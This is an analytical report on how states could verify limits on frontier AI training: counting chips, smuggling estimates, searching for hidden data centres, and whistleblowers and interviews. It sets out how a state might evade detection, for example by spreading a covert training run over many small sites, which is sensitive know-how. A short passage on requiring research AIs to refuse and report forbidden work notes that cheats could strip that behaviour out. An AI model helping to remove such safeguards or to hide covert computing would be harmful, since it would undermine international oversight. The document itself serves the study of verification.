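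To repeat a calculation closely, inspectors would ideally use the same model of chip as the company, but if they distrust its designer, the copies in the shared facility may be compromised too. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company could convert its code to run on chips that the inspectors trust. The two sets of results would then differ slightly even if the company had been honest, so inspectors would have to accept larger differences. Simulating the original chip in software would avoid this, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it would take about 10,000 times as much computing and be practical only at very small scales.

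Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". The shared centre would have to be ready before the first declared run, unless the company stored the files needed for a later check. Governments would also have to agree on which tests the centre may run, since a badly chosen test could extract secrets through its answers.

### How ready the tools are

Harack and colleagues rate whether states could verify various kinds of agreement. For rules on data-centre computing, they answer "No" if governments tried today and "Yes" once governments have made a serious effort for five years.

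Baker and colleagues also found a plausible way to address each obstacle they identified. But they expect a determined state to be able to get around the chip, network and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress on the problems they list. Early funding was modest. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure monitoring devices, and an expected $2–10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly.

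Engineers have since begun to build test systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the firm is building, which combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo also hosted the chip that Kimpson measured. Another company, Lucid Computing, has installed monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo's account gives no error rates for either project.

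| Tool | Stage in 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential Computing | On sale | A pilot with cooperative partners, and many known security flaws |
| Re-running sampled training | Small experiments; Amodo is building a pilot | Promising results against some forgeries |
| Hashing all traffic in and out | Design | Calculations of cost and sampling |
| Recognising training from electrical current | Working equipment on single chips | 188 of 188 hidden bursts found in one experiment; weaker results against some disguises |
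| Limiting hidden work from energy use | Measurements on A100 chips | Hidden share between 0.059 and 1.16 of capacity, depending on conditions |
| Mutually verified data centre | Proposal | No published trial |

Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras immediately. This would show that declared chips had stayed in place, but not what they had computed. Without the new tools, inspectors could learn that only by seeing more of the code and records themselves, which is the access a rival is least likely to allow.

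### If every check worked perfectly

If engineers solved all these problems and governments installed the equipment in every declared centre, inspectors would know that each declared run had happened as described and that the chips in those centres had done nothing else. They still would not know whether a government had an undeclared centre, for example in a disused mine.

Perfect checks on declared centres would, however, make chips hidden in the mine less useful. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could require any model running at large scale in a declared centre to have a declared training history. A government that had secretly trained a model could not then run it in the country's large commercial centres, so it would have to hide enough chips to run the model as well as to train it. This would be a serious obstacle if the government wanted millions of copies working at once,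 but a much smaller one if a few hundred hidden chips were enough to do harm.

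## Finding hidden chips and computing centres

A government that put a computing centre in the disused mine would have to fill it with chips and supply it with electricity. Inspectors can therefore look for missing chips or for the centre itself. Scher and Thiergart recommend doing both, but mainly looking for missing chips. They think a state that already had 5,000 AI chips could probably hide them. Getting the chips unnoticed would be harder if inspectors were watching the factories, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

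### Counting the chips

A full chip account also has to allow for destroyed chips, mistakes in the count and chips that someone may have made in secret:

most that could be hidden = estimated production − chips verified in place − chips verified destroyed + possible error + possible secret production

Many of the missing chips may be broken or sitting in storage, but until inspectors know that, they have to assume someone could be running them.

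Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of AI chips in 2024, so the starting figure has to be an estimate for now. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates it from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation.

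Suppose inspectors account for all but 1 per cent of the 20 million chips. The missing 200,000 would match the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each chip needs 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw 260 megawatts. The chip in the earlier examples is about as fast as an H100, so 200,000 running at 40 per cent of capacity would complete about 6 × 10^26 operations in ninety days.

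A hidden training run of 6 × 10^26 operations would be six times the 10^26 that the largest runs had probably passed by early 2026. If training runs keep growing at their recent rate, a run of this size might soon be ordinary for the leading laboratories. It would still be twenty times the illustrative threshold of 3 × 10^25.

| Share of 20 million missing | H100-equivalents | Power needed | Operations in 90 days |
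|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 × 10^25 |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 260 MW | 6 × 10^26 |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 390 MW | 9 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 2,600 MW | 6 × 10^27 |

To rule out a hidden run at the threshold, inspectors would have to account for about 99.95 per cent of the chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent, which would leave 30 times too many chips unaccounted for. This also gets harder as the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew as fast, it would reach about 50 million chips by the end of 2026, and the 10,000 needed for a run at the threshold would be 0.02 per cent of it.

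The table describes the worst case, in which one organisation has collected every missing chip and can use them all together. But it assumes 16-bit arithmetic, and developers who trained in 8-bit arithmetic, as major laboratories now often do, could perform roughly twice as many operations.

### How accurate the count can be

If inspectors had only public figures, the margin of error would be far larger than the number of missing chips. Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If the total were that uncertain, chipmakers might have sold 30 million H100-equivalents, and inspectors who had found 19.8 million could not rule out another 10 million. Errors for different chipmakers should partly cancel out, so the total is probably better known than this, but hardly to within 1 per cent.

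Inspectors would therefore need the chipmakers' own production and delivery records. If those records were accurate to 1 per cent and negotiators also allowed for 50,000 chips made in secret, the upper limit on hidden chips would rise from 200,000 to 450,000. That many chips could perform 1.4 × 10^27 operations in ninety days.

Inspectors who counted only chips in operation would miss those that had been sold but not yet put to use. Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation, which is why its two totals for the end of 2025 differ by 4 million, twenty times the number in the 1 per cent case. Those chips were in warehouses, on lorries or in unfinished buildings. Inspectors would also need to watch operators destroy worn-out chips, because otherwise an operator could report a working chip as scrap.

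Hidden chips are easier to find because a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI attributes a significant minority of chips to "Other" customers that it cannot identify in detail. If inspectors found every chip that the five companies owned and 97 per cent of the rest, they would still miss about 174,000.

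The same percentage error would also cover far more chips in the United States than in China. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If the total stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, 1 per cent of the American share is 144,000 and 1 per cent of the Chinese share is 20,000. China would have good reason to reject a rule that allowed each side the same percentage of missing chips. Allowing each side the same number would be fairer, but it would require much more precise accounting in the United States.

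Once inspectors have counted the chips, they have to make sure the chips stay in place. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, perimeter controls and visits to check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the chips at a site were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.05 per cent were missing, the sample would have to be about 6,000 for the same chance.

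Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. However, anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart expect that chips secure enough to prevent this would take at least two years to develop. A separate tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit, and it could be fitted only to chips that had already been found.

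### Smuggled and unrecorded chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Their trade gives some idea of how many chips can disappear despite government controls.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China by two methods. The first method starts with the chips alleged in court cases and press reports to have left legitimate supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sold.

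The two methods gave central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, within a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI says the evidence does not allow a confident choice within that range.

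Other analysts have reached broadly similar figures. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the ChinaTalk estimate built on CNAS's, and Epoch AI took part of its dealer calculation from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine American controls significantly.

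Investigators have in effect done chip accounting on one company, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These figures leave about 50,000 unexplained but do not show where they are. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having gone to China.

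If one organisation controlled all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, it could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in ninety days. But reporters have found dealers who sold a few dozen chips a month and others who took orders for hundreds or thousands, which suggests that the chips are now spread among many buyers.

An agreement might also make these chips easier to find. Selling them is legal in China, so the Chinese government could question dealers and buyers whom American investigators cannot reach. The smuggling estimates show how many chips American authorities have lost track of, but Beijing may know where many of them are. However, Beijing could declare most of them and secretly keep the rest, because American inspectors would have no reliable total to check the declaration against.

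Chips that people bought legally before anyone had to keep records pose a similar problem. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would make up only 16 per cent of it after two years. But AI chips generally last several years, and 200,000 missing ones can do as much calculation in their third year as in their first. With better algorithms, the same amount of calculation would train a more capable model.

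### Secret factories

Inspectors could keep a good count of existing chips and still miss new ones from a factory they did not know about. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably prevent this for some years by monitoring the supply chain. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits using very short wavelengths of light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

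*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the field, explains how inspectors could use the number and type of these machines, together with a factory's floor area, to make a rough estimate of the most chips it could produce and how advanced they could be. Inspectors could also count components at several stages of production and confirm that staff destroy the faulty ones.

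Monitoring these machines works less well against a country that makes slower chips with older equipment. Such chips need more power and more factory capacity for the same amount of computing, but a government might accept these drawbacks. Scher and Thiergart also warn that very capable AI systems might help develop ways of making chips that avoid the existing supply chain altogether.

Analysts now disagree publicly about how many chips known factories make. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and Bloomberg published estimates of the Chinese company Huawei's chip production in 2025 that differed by 50 per cent. For a country making 400,000 H100-equivalents a year, an error of that size would be 200,000, as many as in the 1 per cent case. Inspectors inside the factories could estimate output much more accurately than outside analysts. Without such access, a country could hide as many chips made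 in known factories as a secret factory would produce.

Inspectors would also need to know which chips to count. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in American export rules, which mainly covers high-performance data-centre chips. If developers learned to train large models on gaming chips, inspectors would have to count hardware in millions of homes or accept a large gap in their count. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies or informants would probably notice anyone who collected large numbers of gaming chips.

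### Looking for the buildings

Wasil and colleagues list several ways to look for a hidden centre without the inspected state's permission. All of them work better on large sites, and none can always distinguish an AI centre from something ordinary.

Commercial satellites can photograph objects less than a metre across, which may be enough to identify cooling units or deliveries of equipment. But most data centres are not used to train AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to other work. AI's share has probably risen since, but an analyst who found an unfamiliar data centre would still have to work out what kind of chips it contained.

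Public lists of AI centres are particularly incomplete for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower limits, because the data cover only verified systems and information about the country's computing is hard to obtain. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than the public does, but these also cannot photograph chips inside a building.

Infrared cameras detect heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 260-megawatt centre must continuously release about 260 megawatts of heat. Wasil and colleagues think this would be difficult to mask, though they acknowledge that a state could conceal some of its cooling. Factories and power stations also give off heat, and an infrared image does not show whether the heat came from computers.

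Electricity use can reveal a large centre more easily than a small one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the demand of Colossus, which xAI built in Tennessee, at about 300 megawatts in March 2025, equivalent to the electricity used by 250,000 households. A centre with 5,000 H100 chips needs only about 6 megawatts, equivalent to 5,500 American homes. An investigator with local grid records might notice the larger load but would have to rule out many ordinary businesses to find the smaller one.

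National electricity totals are even less helpful. Economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported economic growth to judge whether officials exaggerated it, and Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar comparison to look for undeclared computing. But a large country's grid carries hundreds of gigawatts, so 260 megawatts would be well within the error of most national estimates.

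More efficient chips will make the search harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that leading machines each year performed about 1.34 times as many operations per watt as the year before. After three years at that rate, the hidden 6 × 10^26-operation run would need about 108 megawatts instead of 260.

Construction can give earlier warning than heat or electricity use. A large new centre needs a substation and cooling equipment, and analysts may see builders installing them months before any chips are running. But ordinary cloud companies do the same kind of construction, and a government with spare space in an existing data centre may not need to build anything noticeable.

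Investigators can also follow purchases. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for regions that import far more AI hardware than their declared centres need, and asking banks to report unusual payments to chip suppliers. The American programme Blue Lantern already checks some exported defence equipment before officials grant a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Similar checks could establish whether a buyer of AI chips had installed them where it said it would.

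Trade records are a poor basis for an exact count. AEI, an American think tank, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so it should import roughly 15 per cent of world production. Officially, it accounts for only 3 per cent of world chip imports. Many of the missing chips probably enter the country inside finished products, which customs officers record under other headings. AI chips often travel inside servers, so treaty inspectors would need records of the chips themselves.

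These clues are more useful when combined with chip accounting. An unexplained 50-megawatt load could be a paper mill or a data centre for online shopping. If deliveries of 40,000 AI chips to the same region had also disappeared from the records, inspectors would have a much better reason to request a visit.

### Spreading a programme over many sites

A state could try to avoid notice by dividing its chips among small centres. In a common form of distributed training, each centre trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the centres regularly combine their changes. This normally requires very fast connections, but researchers have reduced the amount of data that has to pass between centres, partly by having them combine their changes less often.

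Companies already train large models across more than one site. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained Gemini Ultra in several data centres, connecting groups of 4,096 chips over its own network. This is good evidence that separate centres can cooperate when their owner controls fast links between them, but weaker evidence that dozens of small, hidden centres could do so over poorer connections. Scher and Thiergart reported progress on this in small experiments and expected it to work at larger scale.

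In their example, a state divides a run that needs 100,000 H100s among twenty centres of 5,000. They suggest that if splitting the run made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government determined to cheat would pay. With the same chips, a ninety-day run would then take 117 days, which gives inspectors more time, but the smaller buildings are much harder to see. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, and the satellite software that Koopmanschap and Barten described would probably not recognise one that small.

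A state with more sites also has more opportunities to make a mistake. If each small centre has an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery during the run, inspectors have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of twenty centres, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there are two. Finding one might lead them to the others through shared suppliers, staff or network connections.

Chip accounting and the search for buildings complement each other only up to a point. A careful count reduces the number of chips a state can hide, which makes a hidden programme less powerful. But a smaller number of chips fits into fewer small buildings, which are harder to find. If only 10,000 chips were missing, two centres of 5,000 could hold them and complete a run at the 3 × 10^25 threshold in ninety days, or somewhat longer allowing for the slowdown from distributed training.

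Scher and Thiergart conclude that searching for secret data centres is unlikely to be the main part of a verification system. They think it might be effective if governments had to worry only about sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. The sceptic's claim that a state could hide a dangerous programme is therefore plausible if the programme needs only several thousand chips, but much less so if it needs several hundred thousand. The state would then have to obtain them without leaving a large gap in the count of chips, and run them at either one conspicuous site or dozens of smaller ones.

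### How long a programme could stay hidden

Estimates of smuggling cover the share of illegal trade that investigators eventually discover, not how quickly they discover it. Public cases are also a poor guide to speed. Epoch AI notes that in the largest American prosecution so far, officials stopped shipments to the suspected buyer long before the indictment made the allegations public. A government may likewise know about a hidden programme for months while outsiders still count it as undetected.

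A simple model shows how much depends on the rate of discovery. If investigators have the same chance of finding a programme each month, then:

chance that it is still hidden = (1 − monthly chance of discovery)^months

| Monthly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% | 8% |
| 20% | 51% | 7% | 0.5% |

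These monthly chances are invented. The true chance would probably change over time, rising when a state was moving chips or building a centre and falling once the centre was running. A programme that had gone undetected for a year would also probably be better hidden than average, so the table may overstate the chance of detection in later months.

Even so, the model shows how demanding the claim in the reference agreement is. To have a 90 per cent chance of discovering a run within sixty days of its start, investigators would need a 68 per cent chance of discovering it each month. If they could also detect the preparations, and these took a year, they would have fourteen months in total and would need a monthly chance of only about 15 per cent.

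How soon inspectors notice that chips are missing therefore matters a great deal. If they compare factory records with deliveries only once a year, a state could divert 10,000 chips and finish a ninety-day run before the next comparison. If they check every delivery within a few weeks, they can start looking for the chips while the state is still installing them.

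## Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A hidden computing centre needs people to install and maintain the chips and train the model, and any of them could tell another government about it. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose depend on such people. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations. Inspectors can interview staff, who may reveal a violation without meaning to. National intelligence agencies recruit informants and intercept communications, usually without the inspected state's consent.

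Large AI projects have had many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out the builders, suppliers and accountants who might know about an undeclared data centre.

### How a report would reach another state

A government hiding a programme might film its staff or tamper with their computers, so they could not safely report it by encrypted message. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifying state has secured. If they all go, and every visit is the same length, their employer cannot tell who reported something.

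At the office, employees could read their company's declarations on a computer, supervised by representatives of both sides who could not see the screen. An engineer who had spent the spring on a training run might notice that the declaration described the chips for that run as idle. She could report the discrepancy without knowing that it was part of a covert programme. Inspectors would check the file's hash to confirm that the company had shown her the same declaration it gave them.

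The inspected state might send impostors to interviews or keep some people away. Inspectors could check interviewees' identities against published research and social media, and test whether they knew what their jobs required. One of the impostors could also report the deception. But companies such as the chipmaker TSMC have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors could interview only the most relevant ones.

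Inspectors can use a tip to decide where to look, though it is not proof. They could compare a report about a declared data centre with the centre's checkpoints and power readings, and request access to an undeclared one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives a council the power to approve challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspected sites. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. If approving a challenge inspection counts as a proactive decision, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no state has ever requested one.

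The accused also need protection from false reports and from spying. Baker and colleagues would let employees describe a violation and give leads, but not hand over models, data or code. Both sides would agree on the interview questions beforehand, so a company could check with its staff whether inspectors had asked anything else. Inspectors could also limit rewards to reports they had independently confirmed.

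Investigators might have a lot of reports to check. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if investigators reject them. If investigators often believed them, companies would have less reason to obey the rules, since they might be punished anyway.

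Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers, mostly from large companies and government agencies. At least 57 per cent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least 87 per cent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Beri and Baker recommend rewards, witness protection and visas for foreign whistleblowers, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests extending asylum to their families. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. A treaty violation might not lead to a fine, so governments would need another way to fund rewards.

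Interviews could use the same office. Inspectors would question several people separately about the same months, then compare their answers with one another and with the declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that the interviewee's own country might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. This would protect the interviewee from foreign pressure, but an engineer who fears her government is unlikely to confess in front of one of its officials.

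Lie detectors would not solve this problem. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs on their own staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose five of 500 employees know about a violation, and a machine catches 80 per cent of liars but wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people. It would flag four of the five, along with about 50 innocent colleagues. Inspectors might use such results to decide whom to question again, but not as evidence of guilt. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

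Intelligence agencies gather reports from informants and intercepted messages, and their governments decide whether to share them. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Baker and colleagues would leave spying to these agencies, since states would face new risks if an international body did it too. A government may refuse to say how it knows something, because doing so could expose its informant. Inspectors then cannot judge the report directly, and the accused cannot answer it properly. The best solution is for inspectors to treat the report as a lead and gather evidence that they can show to both sides.

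Agencies would probably start with people who have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people work on relevant research, and suggests watching for unusual hiring and chip rentals. The group is much smaller if the cheat also has to defeat security features inside chips. Academics interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated there were 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States and at least 200 serious ones in Europe. A verifying state might be able to give most of the leading researchers a chance to report being approached.

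### The arithmetic of secrecy

The chance that an insider exposes a programme depends on how many people know about it and for how long. If everyone has the same small chance of exposing it each year, and they all act independently, then:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − yearly chance per person)^(people × years)

If 500 people know about a covert programme and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it each year, the chance that at least one does so within three years is 78 per cent.

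The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and the one well-known attempt to estimate the rate produced much lower figures. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked whether thousands of people could have kept a faked Moon landing secret. He estimated the rate from three American secrets that insiders had exposed.

One was PRISM, a surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades, even after penicillin had proved effective. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods, which helped convict innocent people.

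Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the date it was exposed. The table's last column applies each rate to the 500-person programme.

| Source of the rate | People Grimes counted | Years before exposure | Yearly chance per person | Chance of exposure, 500 people over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 0.6% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 0.6% |
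| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 31% |
| Invented example | – | – | 1,000 in a million | 78% |

Grimes's own formula compounds the risk slightly differently and would give 69 per cent in the last row, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty about the rate.

Grimes deliberately made the lowest estimate favour the conspirators by counting the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 in the PRISM case, though most of them probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 had known, the rate would be about 120 in a million, and the chance of exposing the 500-person programme would rise from 0.6 to 17 per cent. On the other hand, as he acknowledges, the sample may make exposure look more likely than it is, because all three secrets came out and nobody can include secrets that remain hidden.

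Researchers also have to decide whether an internal report counts as exposure. Frederic Whitehurst, who revealed the FBI's failings, sent his superiors hundreds of letters between 1992 and 1997 before the matter became public in 1998. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported inside their own organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it. With a protected route to foreign inspectors, some might therefore report outside their organisation years sooner.

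Even so, reports might come too late. At the invented rate of 0.1 per cent per person a year, 500 people would have only an 8 per cent chance of exposing a programme within sixty days. If they also knew about the programme during a year of preparation, the chance would be 44 per cent over the fourteen months. A 90 per cent chance within sixty days would require a yearly rate of about 2.8 per cent per person. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a ninety-day training run could finish well before then.

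### Why people's choices depend on one another

Grimes's model assumes that leaks are independent events. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which reuses the model, describes the process as memoryless, meaning that past silence does not change the chance of a leak. In a real programme, however, staff share an employer and a security service, and often a belief in their work.

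*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of a "defectible" conspiracy, one whose members can gain a lot and lose little by revealing it. A government can change these gains and losses for all members at once. It can recruit people who believe that the rival is cheating too, or punish one suspected informant so harshly that the others keep quiet.

It can also divide the work so that most people see only their own part. If only 40 of the 500 understood that the programme was forbidden, the chance of exposure in three years would fall from 78 to 11 per cent. Inspectors could partly make up for this by asking the other 460 to check declarations about their own work, as the engineer did.

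Suppose that a verifying state considers its rival equally likely to have weak or strong internal security. If each person discloses the programme at the 0.1 per cent rate under weak security and at the PRISM rate under strong security, the overall chance of exposing a 500-person programme in three years is 39 per cent. A 5,000-person programme would almost certainly be exposed under weak security, but the overall chance would still be only 53 per cent, because strong security would keep nearly everyone silent. More potential witnesses therefore add little assurance if one government can silence them all.

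Harsh security can also backfire. Grimes suggests that rapidly removing conspirators could cause panic and division among the rest, which would make a leak more likely.

### Fewer researchers, fewer witnesses

AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers. In June 2026 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* described people as still important to this work, but predicted that the balance between human and AI work would shift substantially within several years. The companies themselves measure how much they have automated, so outsiders have little independent evidence of how small a covert team could be.

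If automation reduced the 500 people to 50, the chance of exposure within three years would fall from 78 to 14 per cent at the 0.1 per cent rate. It would return to 78 per cent only if each remaining person were ten times as likely to expose the programme.

Even if AI can do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect a programme to still involve some people, including leaders and the staff who build and maintain data centres. An electrician can report that a data centre exists even if she does not know what its models can do. However, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Better algorithms would therefore reduce the number of witnesses, because a programme would need fewer chips and could use a smaller facility.

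An agreement could require AI systems that do research to refuse forbidden work and report it. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat could remove this behaviour or never build it in, but the people who did so would be potential witnesses. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably make current models follow agreed principles after a few years of research, but that doing so with much more capable models might be extremely difficult. Inspectors could at least monitor declared AI systems more closely than they monitor people, since this raises fewer legal and moral objections.

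### Where these layers work best

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues think they could be the most readily available of the six layers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers is unclear.

The main objection is that these layers probably work worst against secretive governments, whose rivals most need assurance. Beri and Baker's sample cannot show how people behave under such governments, because 73 per cent of the cases are American and all are successful disclosures. Many American whistleblowers could turn to newspapers, courts or legislators. A government that controls all of these can also watch its scientists closely and threaten their relatives. The Soviet biological weapons programme had been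 breaking a treaty for well over a decade when Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

Beijing would probably learn more about American laboratories from voluntary disclosures than Washington would learn about Chinese ones. Requiring employees to visit a protected office would reduce this imbalance, because Chinese employees could then disclose what they know without relying on a free press. But the Chinese government would have to cooperate, and it could choose which employees went and rehearse their answers. If it refused to send anyone, Washington would have reason for suspicion but not proof, because a government may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding a programme, as Saddam Hussein did out of fear for his own security.

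The objection is much weaker when a company breaks the rules without its government's knowledge. The government then has its own reasons to protect the whistleblower, and can search the company's offices and question its suppliers. Even a government running its own covert programme would have fewer researchers to choose from, since it could hire only those it trusted completely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a covert project and chip owners willing to supply one. A researcher who received a genuine offer would then have to worry that it was a trap.

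## How much certainty is enough

Chip counts, power meters and informants would each miss some covert programmes. Before a government signs an agreement, it has to decide which violations it could tolerate missing, and how large a chance of missing the others it would accept.

The standard for verification could be certainty, meaning that no violation could escape notice. No arms agreement has met this standard. Harack and colleagues say that perfect certainty was never achievable or practical, and The Foreign Service Journal (2009) says that no agreement is 100 per cent verifiable.

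A less demanding government might ask for a good chance of detecting any violation, however small. Under the reference agreement, that would include declaring a run two days late. Inspectors could meet this standard and still fail to protect anyone, for example if they discovered a huge secret run a month after it ended, when the violator would already have the model.

American arms-control specialists came to favour a standard based on how serious a breach is and how soon it is detected. Fetter (1998), in a paper on shrinking nuclear arsenals, wrote that an agreement is verifiable only if its members can detect militarily important cheating early enough to respond and stop the cheater from gaining by it. By this standard, a late declaration hardly matters, but finding a secret training run a month late is a failure.

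### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Americans argued over this standard in 1979, when the Senate was considering SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. In *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, Aspin (1979) argued that American satellites and sensors could detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating, but did not claim they could detect every breach.

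The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman wrote for a mock Senate hearing, called verification adequate if it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation". They thought it pointless to pursue the slightest violation, because no court had power over both the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States wanted the treaty's benefits, and winning legal arguments would not secure them.

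Milburn and Watman also estimated the chance of catching a secret missile programme. The Soviet Union would have to hide the development, testing, production and deployment of a new missile. If the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, it would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. This assumes that the chances of noticing each stage are independent, which might not hold if the Soviet Union had a good deception plan. But Milburn and Watman expected a major weapons programme to take at least ten years, so even a slow discovery could be useful.

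The New York Times reported in April 1979 that Defense Secretary Harold Brown expected to need about a year to regain the ability "to verify adequately" after the United States had lost two listening posts in Iran. He thought the gap was tolerable because the Soviet Union would need years to complete a violation. A year-long gap would be too long for an AI agreement, because a state could finish four ninety-day training runs in that time.

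The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested an ability nobody could attain. They spoke instead of adequacy, and graded their confidence in it from very low to high.

The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with one it called "effective", which it meant to be stricter. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* gives the critics' case that verification had not deterred Soviet violations, and that many of these were militarily significant. Its main examples are a new missile, the SS-25, and a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defences. Others agreed that the radar was a violation but doubted that it would have helped to shoot down American missiles. Both sides applied the test of military significance but disagreed about whether the radar met it.

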